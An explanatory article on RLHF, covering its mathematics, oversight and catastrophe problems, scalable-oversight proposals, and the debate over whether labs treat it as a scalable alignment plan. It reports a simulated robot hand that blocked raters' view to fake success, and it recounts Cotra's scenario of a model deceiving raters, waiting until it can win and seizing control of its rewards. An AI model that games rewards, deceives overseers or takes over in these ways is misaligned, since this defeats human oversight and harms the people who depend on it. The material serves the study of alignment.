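# Was RLHF ever proposed as a scalable solution to AI alignment?

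## How RLHF works and what it would mean for it to scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to score well on that prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the modern version with simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reported that RLHF had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, and listed GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples.

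AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that behave as their users intend. Critics often treat RLHF as the AI laboratories' plan for aligning systems far more capable than people, and argue that it will fail on such systems. Many of the researchers who developed RLHF reply that they never proposed it as that plan, and that it was a step toward better ways of supervising AI. Much of the disagreement depends on what RLHF does and where its training signal comes from.

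### The three steps

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, shows the whole procedure. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to write good responses to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and others from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

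Imitation needs someone who can do the task. The next step needs only someone who can recognise when a model has done it well. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices:

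$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater picks response $A$ over response $B$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in favor of $A$ gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

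Only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the trained model. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Rewards measure how readily people choose one response over another, and whether a response is true affects its reward only so far as it affects their choices.

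The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm shifts the model toward responses that score well. The reward model saves labour, since having a person score every attempt would be prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 comparisons.

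The quantity that this step maximises is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The prompt is $x$ and the response is $y$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, which researchers call the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses drawn from that policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

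$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on responses that the starting model rarely gave. Finally, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move further from the starting model to increase reward. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

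The KL penalty is needed partly because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. A policy that moves far enough from those responses will find ones that score highly but have little merit. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pure reward maximisation would be a problem even with a flawless reward. It puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, so the model would lose its variety and keep repeating itself.

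### A worked example

To see what training does, suppose the starting model gives one of two answers to a question, each with probability 0.5. One is correct and has reward 1. The other is wrong but persuasive, and has reward 2 because raters preferred it.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

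The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With equal starting probabilities, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are $e^{2/\beta}/e^{1/\beta} = e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, they are about 55 to 1, and it gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

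A reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer the wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, so at $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives that answer exactly as often as the raters would choose it. At $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model makes this common human mistake almost every time, even though the reward model predicts the raters perfectly.

Raising $\beta$ only softens this. At $\beta = 4$ the wrong answer still comes up 56% of the time, and no positive value brings it below the 50% where it started, because the penalty carries no information about which answer is true. Swap the two rewards, on the other hand, and the same calculation gives the correct answer 98% of the time. (Real training only approximates the optimum, and experiments on what happens when developers push hard against a learned reward come later.)

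So the outcome depends heavily on who or what does the judging, and the mathematics doesn't specify this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the objective is the same whether the reward $r$ comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness. The source of the reward is usually called the overseer, and it can be a person working alone, an AI system (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), or a person with AI help.

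### Two meanings of "scale"

When Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they wanted a method that "scales to large problems", they were mostly worried about whether a few hours of human time could steer a system that needs thousands of hours of practice. RLHF did scale in that sense, and InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, is good evidence of it.

The alignment dispute is about a more demanding kind of scalability than cheap labeling, since cheap labels don't help if they are wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a scalable technique as one that keeps working for agents with superhuman performance across a wide range of domains, and treats anything less as a stopgap.

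*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can demonstrate them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. RLHF is useful for tasks that people cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. The difficulty starts with tasks where people cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes the same boundary as two lines on a graph. The difficulty of what AI systems can do keeps rising, but the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it, and he expects RLHF to start failing around where the lines cross.

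### The oversight problem and the catastrophe problem

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris divides what could go wrong into oversight problems and catastrophe problems. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* traces this division to an earlier post by Paul Christiano.

The oversight problem is that the overseer does not know, or is wrong about, whether an output is good. For example, a homeowner might choose between two electricians by looking at the finished kitchen. The homeowner cannot see the wiring behind the wall, so the choice does not reflect whether it is safe. The problem is worse if one electrician skimps on the wiring and uses the time saved to fit neater sockets, because the homeowner will then prefer the dangerous job.

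Something close to this has happened in training. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, while raters judged it from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to block the raters' view of the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct an error of this kind. The 2017 algorithm allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which is a sensible way to handle lapses of attention because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if most raters err in the same direction, their mistake becomes part of the reward, as in the worked example.

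The catastrophe problem is that a model can behave well whenever anyone judges it and still do irreversible harm later, even if every judgement was correct. Suppose a bookkeeper's accounts pass ten annual audits, and in the eleventh year the bookkeeper gets sole control of the pension fund and empties it. Better audits of the first ten years would have found nothing wrong, because the accounts really were in order. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. A model that would behave well everywhere gets the same reward as one that behaves well only in the situations that came up in training, and the objective has no term that distinguishes them.

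Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* explains why ordinary mistakes are less worrying. If no small number of decisions matters much, the developer can let the system err, collect data on the errors and retrain. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, $k$ the delay before the developer can retrain on new data, and $T$ the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to at most the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision then shrinks toward zero as decisions accumulate. The supporting theorem covers a simpler class of models than neural networks, and Christiano offers a heuristic argument for neural networks. The bound is informative only if $\rho k$ is small relative to everything at stake. If one decision can empty a pension fund, $\rho$ is as large as the whole fund,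 and retraining comes too late to prevent the loss.

A "low stakes" setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the pieces, the oversight problem alone can cause a disaster there, though more slowly.

### Methods for helping the overseer

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to keep supervision reliable when the work is too hard for people to judge unaided. These methods usually give the overseer help from AI systems. Researchers published the three best-known proposals in 2018, and all three still need judgements that take a lot of work to make.

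In debate, two AI systems give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed training both systems to win, on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge the point where this line of argument ends, rather than weigh every consideration about the two places. By analogy with complexity theory, a judge with limited time who watches perfect play could settle any problem in PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it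 takes), whereas a judge who assesses answers directly could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could carry out exponentially long simulations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols that require far less computation from the honest debater. Because people do not have time to judge every debate, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict their verdicts, as in the 2017 RLHF paper.

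Iterated amplification makes the judge stronger by adding assistants. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, so the next round begins with better assistants. At first the copies return nonsense and the person is in effect working alone, but later the person mostly coordinates. Because the person's decisions about how to split and recombine are scarce, a second model learns to imitate them and produces most of the training data. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. They needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, compared with tens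 of millions of examples for ordinary supervised learning. Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real tasks. For many important applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the assisted person and train the model to maximise it, which would be RLHF with a better overseer.

Recursive reward modelling repeats the RLHF loop. Leike and colleagues proposed first training agents on tasks that people can judge, then using those agents to help people judge the next agent's harder work, and so on. To train a system that writes long engineering reports, for example, agents from earlier rounds might check the calculations or compare each quotation with its source, and a person would use their findings to rate the report. The scheme assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it.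 Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a bare "yes" or "no" may be as hard to check as to work out, though asking for an explanation as well should make evaluation easier than production again. Each round needs a new reward model, and the user has to provide the feedback to train it.

Anything that lets a model learn more from fewer comparisons would therefore help all three. All three are also answers to the oversight problem. Even with the best possible assistants, the bookkeeper's auditors would find nothing wrong in the first ten years of accounts, because those accounts are in order. For the catastrophe problem, Christiano looks to other tools, such as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model on them.

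### Three things "proposed as a solution" can mean

The strongest reading is that RLHF is a *sufficient method*, meaning that by itself it would align AI systems of any capability. Good evidence that a developer proposed this would be a document in which the developer says so, or at least a plan that relies on RLHF alone for systems beyond their raters' competence. Praise for results on existing models is not enough. Ouyang and colleagues called fine-tuning with human feedback "a promising direction" for alignment, which someone could write while expecting the method to eventually stop working. Whether RLHF is sufficient is a separate question. Evidence for that would have to show that rewards keep tracking quality on work that raters cannot check, and that good behaviour under evaluation carries over to situations where a single bad act is irreversible.

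A more modest reading treats RLHF as a *building block*, a component of some larger method that might scale. It is easy to show that researchers proposed this, since debate and recursive reward modelling both use a learned model of human judgement. Showing that the larger method works takes experiments as well as designs. The experiments would need to show that people judge better with AI help than without it, on questions where the experimenters know the answer, and that models trained on the better judgements also improve. The historical claim that RLHF led to these methods would need evidence that they depended on its results or tools, beyond the fact that they came later.

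RLHF may also be the *working default*, the method a developer relies on in practice, whatever it says it plans to use later. A developer can deny in every paper that RLHF is sufficient and still release models that depend on it, so the evidence has to come from its conduct: who or what judged the outputs of its released models, which other safeguards could have stopped a release, and whether the promised successor was in use by the time the models' work became too hard for the raters to judge. Casper and colleagues ask for scrutiny of a similar gap, between RLHF as an "alignment strategy" and RLHF as an "engineering tool".

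## The case that RLHF is the laboratories' plan and will fail

Critics who say that RLHF cannot scale usually argue along these lines:

1. The AI laboratories align their models with RLHF.
2. RLHF depends on people judging a model's outputs.
3. People cannot reliably judge the work of systems much more capable than they are.
4. So the laboratories' plan will fail on such systems.

The opening premise is true of ChatGPT and many models since. But the conclusion is about far more capable systems, and it follows only if the laboratories still rely on RLHF when they build them. A critic could support this by showing either that a company considers RLHF sufficient or that it keeps using RLHF by default because it has nothing better ready. If a company instead uses RLHF as a building block within debate or recursive reward modelling, the human judges have AI help, so the critic would also have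 to show that people with such help cannot judge the work.

### Cotra's path from human feedback to takeover

Ajeya Cotra worked through the argument in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She considers a method she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks", in which a company trains one large neural network on a wide range of hard jobs, using reinforcement learning on people's judgements and other measures of performance. The method is broader than RLHF because some of the reward can come from automatic checks, such as whether code compiles. She concentrates on the human part because many researchers already agreed that fully automatic rewards were risky but were mostly optimistic about human feedback.

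Cotra concluded that AI systems would more likely than not take over, given three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that the method keeps working as models grow, until they can do frontier science on their own. The third is that companies make only a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday misbehaviour but taking only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra found the second assumption plausible. She wrote that she made the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them.

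The next part of the argument is a scenario in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist can do at a computer. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people's actions, and then to earn reward on tasks such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. When the staff catch Alex deceiving someone, they penalise the behaviour, add similar cases to the training data and test again. Eventually they can't devise a test that reveals any bad behaviour.

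A model that can do this work would also understand its own situation. It would have read about machine learning, written training code, and learned from its ratings what the raters look for and what they miss. Cotra expects it to know that it is a model in training as clearly as it knows that dropped objects fall.

Raters make mistakes, and such a model could often predict them. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. She says a model is "playing the training game" when it does whatever earns the most reward, including looking safe, even when that conflicts with what people intended.

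Better ratings reduce the incentive to deceive without reversing it. Suppose the raters misjudge 50 tasks out of 10,000. An honest model loses reward on those 50, while a model that gives the raters what they expect does not. They score the same on the rest. If Magma hires better raters and cuts the errors to 5, the honest model still scores lower. With no errors at all, the two tie. Cotra argues that other simple remedies, such as asking for explanations or setting traps in which lying looks advantageous, change which behavior earns the most reward but don't stop the model from doing whatever earns it.

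This is probably the most disputable step. It shows which strategy earns more reward, but not whether training would find that strategy when the honest one does almost as well. Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy for a network to learn. She was unpersuaded, and thought it dangerous to bet that deep learning would be strong enough to automate science yet happen to favour a strategy that earns less reward.

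Up to this point the harm is modest, mostly flattery and white lies. It grows when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies improve chips and software, so Magma can run more and better copies. Soon the staff understand events about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer assess particular decisions, so they reward Alex based on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

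At some point the copies could seize control of the rewards, which would earn them more reward than continuing to please the staff. Cotra thinks a takeover is also likely if training has given Alex some other goal, since human control would get in the way of most goals. If a copy tries too early and fails, Magma penalises the attempt, and training then favours models that wait until they can win.

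The argument therefore combines the oversight problem, through which Alex learns to deceive its raters, with the catastrophe problem, which makes one successful deception irreversible. Cotra does not attribute this plan to any real company. She says that several major companies were scaling up models trained with something like her baseline, and that her impression from informal conversations was that many researchers would bet on it working. Her baseline excludes advanced versions of debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, and she mentions that researchers inside the companies were working on safer training methods. Her post describes what she thinks would happen if those methods were not ready in time, so citing it as proof that the laboratories' plan will fail leaves out her assumptions.

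She worried that the assumptions might still come true. If the least cautious companies race ahead, she wrote, the world may get a naive safety effort regardless of what the more careful companies intended.

### Critics of the method itself

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 compendium of problems with RLHF does not attribute a plan to the laboratories either. It lists twenty numbered problems, plus a "problem 0", which is that RLHF is confusing. Junior alignment researchers, including Segerie, had taken it for a reasonable solution to the problem of specifying what an AI system should aim for. Some of the entries are practical, such as the one about a model that OpenAI trained too hard to produce positive sentiment, until it steered every text toward a wedding party. Others concern deception, or raters who repeatedly make the same predictable errors.

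The list is less damning than its length suggests. Segerie expected many of the ordinary failures to disappear as models improved, though without much confidence. He said the last few entries were not specifically points against RLHF, since no other technique had solved them. He also restricted the list to the narrow version of RLHF, as used in ChatGPT, and said human feedback might still be useful as a building block. The list is a fair critique of the claim that RLHF is sufficient, but it names no laboratory that makes that claim.

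Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar criticism in August 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Karpathy wrote that RLHF rewards what looks good to people instead of what solves the problem, and that developers cannot run it for long before the model learns to game the reward model. This is an engineering reason to use RLHF sparingly, and is not evidence of what anyone intends to do with superhuman systems.

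Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared RLHF to painting a rusty old car full of holes in order to sell it. Genbeta's *Es un montón de basura* reports the comparison, which he made in a talk in early 2025. In an October 2025 interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that people tell the model "good" or "bad", much as one trains a dog. He called the resulting shaping "fairly superficial" because somebody else can take the same model and shape it differently.

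Hinton's objection that a second company could cheaply retrain the model would apply however competent the first company's raters were. It would also apply to a model trained through debate or recursive reward modelling, so it counts against fine-tuning in general, at least where outsiders can get hold of the model. He uses the rusty car metaphor to make a different claim, that feedback leaves deeper faults in place, but a metaphor cannot show whether that is true.

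*The Problem* (2025) is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI. It argues that developers "hammer" models into apparent obedience through long iteration and feedback, which changes their surface behaviour without giving them the intended goals. Its main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection had a simple criterion, reproductive success, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that stopped guiding them to good nutrition once they invented junk food. Similarly, a model trained on a perfect reward could still end up pursuing something that only coincided with the reward during training.

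If MIRI is right, better judges would not solve the laboratories' problem, because it arises after the judgement is made. The argument applies whether or not any company believes that RLHF is sufficient, since it covers every method that selects models by their behaviour. But it also requires a reason to expect goals to diverge from training in this particular way, and the evidence for that is thinner. The essay points to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, whose strange conversations showed the public less polished behaviour. Sydney shows that behavioural training can be patchy, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals a better-trained model would have.

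### Critics of written plans

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* reported that Yudkowsky and Soares, both harsh critics of RLHF, strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a blog post describing its approach to alignment research. They disagreed with the approach, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But a written plan puts an organisation's crucial assumptions in one place, where other people can find the mistakes.

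The post challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had any plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals at the two companies had different plans that nobody had reconciled. Bensinger noted that they had not shown the companies a draft and might be wrong.

The discussion below the post was unusually specific because readers had a document to argue with. One reader responded to the plan with three existing essays: one against RLHF and its trial-and-error approach, one against splitting up problems as debate does, and one against using AI systems to align other AI systems. Another quoted OpenAI's admission that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. This reader objected that the plan included no way to find out whether that was so and no procedure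 for changing course, and summed it up as building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again.

That summary is unkind, but it is about something OpenAI had actually proposed. It also shows why the four-line argument does not fit this plan well. The plan already included AI help for human judges, so a critic who only pointed out that unaided people cannot judge superhuman work would have been agreeing with OpenAI.

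Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that all the laboratories were using RLHF and its variants to align current models, and that it worked pretty well for them. But he said it was "widely acknowledged by everyone working on it" that RLHF probably would not scale to superhuman models. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, proposing a complicated business plan along with the computer code to carry it out. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws, but it is too complex for a person to follow, and nobody can tell whether the model's own answer is honest.

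Aschenbrenner attacked the plan for what came after, which was to push RLHF-like methods as far as they would go, use AI systems to strengthen human supervision, and then get minimally aligned systems to help with alignment research. He was embarrassed that this was the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan, and wanted it to be "Plan B or Plan E". It depended on progress being slow enough for researchers to correct their mistakes, and a company might have to decide whether to release a superhuman system while still unsure whether it was safe.

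This describes the target accurately, except perhaps for the word "everyone", for which he offered no survey or quotation. If the people who work on RLHF do agree that it will stop working, they learn nothing from being shown this again, and the useful question is whether its successors will work.

At least one written proposal comes closer to what the four-line argument attacks. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, suggested in 2025 that AI systems should learn mainly from signals in their environment, such as measurements, with user feedback as the top-level goal that determines which signals to pursue. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) quotes the proposal and argues that it won't work, because a system may satisfy its reward in a way nobody wanted, or learn a goal that matches the reward only in training.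 But the proposal comes from two researchers, and their essay alone doesn't show that a laboratory has adopted it as its alignment plan.

### The "worst possible thing" and the reply

*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024) predicts that AI systems will end up in unrestricted conflict with one another, and defines the alignment problem as making the outcome good for people. It argues that RLHF would not help because people could not give feedback quickly enough or tell whether an attack on an enemy system would also hit bystanders. It adds that the winner might be a cobbled-together scam program whose makers had never tried to use RLHF responsibly.

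The post argues that RLHF is harmful as well as useless. RLHF makes AI more useful, which speeds up its development. It also persuades people that alignment is under control and hides faults that alignment researchers could otherwise have studied. The post gives the example of a developer who can use RLHF to train either a model that removes spambots or a better spambot, and says the spambot is easier to make.

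One reader replied that value alignment, meaning giving an AI system good values of its own, was never the point of RLHF, and doubted that Paul Christiano and the others had intended it to solve that problem. The reader saw RLHF as a way to get useful behaviour from models in a world where neither their abilities nor their capacity for deception increases suddenly. The reader suspected that the disagreement was about what the danger from AI looks like and had little to do with RLHF.

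The reply is a guess about other people's intentions and cites no documents, but it is right that the standard doesn't fit the work. It is unreasonable to judge the early work on Atari games or instruction-following by its usefulness in a war between AI systems, a far larger problem than the work addressed. The reply does not answer the complaint about false reassurance, because people can take too much comfort from a method whatever its inventors intended.

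The post criticizes the optimistic view that RLHF has shown alignment to be quite tractable. It names nobody who holds this view, but some people do. Quintin Pope said in an October 2023 debate, recorded as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, that alignment "has been basically solved", and Shapira pointed out to him that this was more optimistic than OpenAI would officially be. *alignment is proven tractable* is milder and distinguishes a tractable problem from a solved one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It would be a mistake, however, to take this opinion for the laboratories' plan.

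### The argument from deployment

What a company deploys is better evidence of its plan than what it promises. This supports the opening premise better than anything in that post, and it holds even if no laboratory calls RLHF sufficient. A company can easily announce that AI-assisted oversight will replace RLHF one day, then put off the change at every release. A release shows what the company considered good enough when it had customers and a reputation to lose. If it keeps releasing stronger models that depend on RLHF while the replacement remains a research project, then RLHF is its plan for practical purposes.

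Cotra's post explains how this could happen. Training on feedback works well on the faults that customers and journalists notice, such as prejudiced remarks or deleting an entire codebase, and those are the faults that prevent a company from selling a model. Once they are fixed, the model looks safe, and ordinary tests don't reveal the remaining danger. With rivals about to release their own models, even a company that cares a great deal about safety could go ahead.

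Going ahead with RLHF has brought large rewards. At an October 2026 press event covered in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Hinton said that RLHF made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Much less effort went into successors to RLHF, at least early on. Aschenbrenner counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in 2023, out of roughly 400 at the company.

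A successor was not obviously ready by the autumn of 2026 either. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said at the same event that the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". He said that various groups were pursuing alternatives, but that it was unclear which would succeed or when. *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (Zuesse, 2026) reproduces a rough transcript of a CNN interview that quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist at Anthropic, as saying that there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. The transcript is a poor source, with obvious errors, but the remark fits Yudkowsky's impression of four years earlier. It contradicts the claim that RLHF is the plan for such systems. It also makes the argument from deployment more worrying, because a company with no plan still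 has to use some method to train its next model.

The argument has two weak points. First, using RLHF on today's model shows that a company thinks it good enough for that model, but not that the company proposes to use it for much more capable ones. That inference would be fair only if the company still relied on RLHF once its models were much more capable. Second, a company may train with human ratings, automatic checks and AI judges together, and may rely on monitoring or restricted access for the risks that remain after training. Knowing that it "uses RLHF" is therefore not enough to determine how much depends on unaided human feedback.

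The record of deployment can support the claim that RLHF is a working default, but it cannot by itself show that anyone proposed RLHF as a sufficient method. The more informative cases are models whose work raters can no longer check, and these may arrive soon. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become extremely hard for people to follow, which would leave them relying on AI systems to review other AI systems.

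## The case that RLHF was a first step

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Some people in AI safety were saying that the research had done more harm than good, partly by making AI profitable sooner. He replied that RLHF was the simplest version of an approach that might work, and that researchers needed to build the simple version before they could fix its problems.

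### Why begin with a method that might fail

His argument starts from views he says he already held in 2015. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then to train the system to take actions they would rate highly. The alternatives he had in mind include writing human values as a formula and formally defining a property such as having little impact on the world.

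He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and thought they might be "totally unworkable". One difficulty is the oversight problem, which is that consequences are hard to evaluate. The other is the catastrophe problem, which he describes as a "treacherous turn" that does damage too fast for anyone to correct.

Christiano saw RLHF's limitations as a reason to work on it, because many of the proposed fixes have the same basic structure. Debate and iterated amplification still train on human judgements, but each judgement takes more work. Adversarial training needs judgements too, because someone has to decide whether a model's response to a contrived situation was acceptable. So even a researcher who thought plain RLHF was hopeless would want a way to train a model on a small number of judgements that each take a lot of work.

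Before 2017, according to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was too impractical to reach superhuman levels, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* weakened that objection by showing that simulated agents could learn complex new behaviours from about an hour of human time.

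### What happened between 2015 and 2021

Christiano says he first wrote about the subject in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered using a program in place of the human rater. Dario Amodei, who was then his manager and now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Using a program would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements, but it would not have tested how well people judge. Christiano considered it anyway, which suggests that he mainly wanted to test how many judgements an agent needs.

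He hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, then move on to a first prototype of iterated amplification with language models around the end of that year. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried RLHF on LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers have since replaced, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano recalls that Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and was even more convinced that language models were the right place to do it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it, and Ryan Lowe eventually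 led that work as a separate team. Others began to study simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a task. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike replaced him.

Christiano estimated that both of his target dates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from mid-2017, that would put the amplification prototype in early 2021, around the time he left. RLHF was therefore on its way into products while the second step was still confined to simple settings. This fits a sincere plan that ran late, but it also fits a company that adopted the profitable part of a plan and was slower with the rest.

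Christiano has acknowledged that he expected debate and methods for splitting up tasks to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not do well even on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He considers this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suit smaller models.

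### The benefits Christiano expected

Christiano gives several separate reasons for building RLHF early, and each leads to somewhat different predictions.

Christiano thinks most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. In 2016, a researcher would have persuaded few colleagues to work on a speculative failure that human feedback wouldn't fix. Nobody had built a human feedback system for language or seen the failure, and existing models had plenty of more ordinary faults. If he is right, more researchers should have turned to the remaining problems once RLHF had dealt with the ordinary ones. Some older research should also have become unnecessary, because he thought much of it was needed only if RLHF required far too much human data. It would count against his view if researchers had mostly kept refining plain RLHF.

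With a working system, people can also test their predictions about how it will fail. Christiano thought the uncertainties were huge and that the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. On his view, RLHF would produce realistic examples of misled overseers while models were still weak enough to study safely. The robot hand that hid an object from its raters was an early example. Researchers can also create such examples on purpose by training a model with a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. If the important failures appeared only in systems too dangerous to experiment on, people would have learned much less from building RLHF early.

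People disagree about how much such experiments can teach. Christiano expects a weak system that overpowers a weak overseer to have a lot in common with a strong system that overpowers a strong one. One commenter doubted that the lessons would carry over unless the weak system had acquired its abilities in the same way as the dangerous one, and worried that building such a system could advance those abilities.

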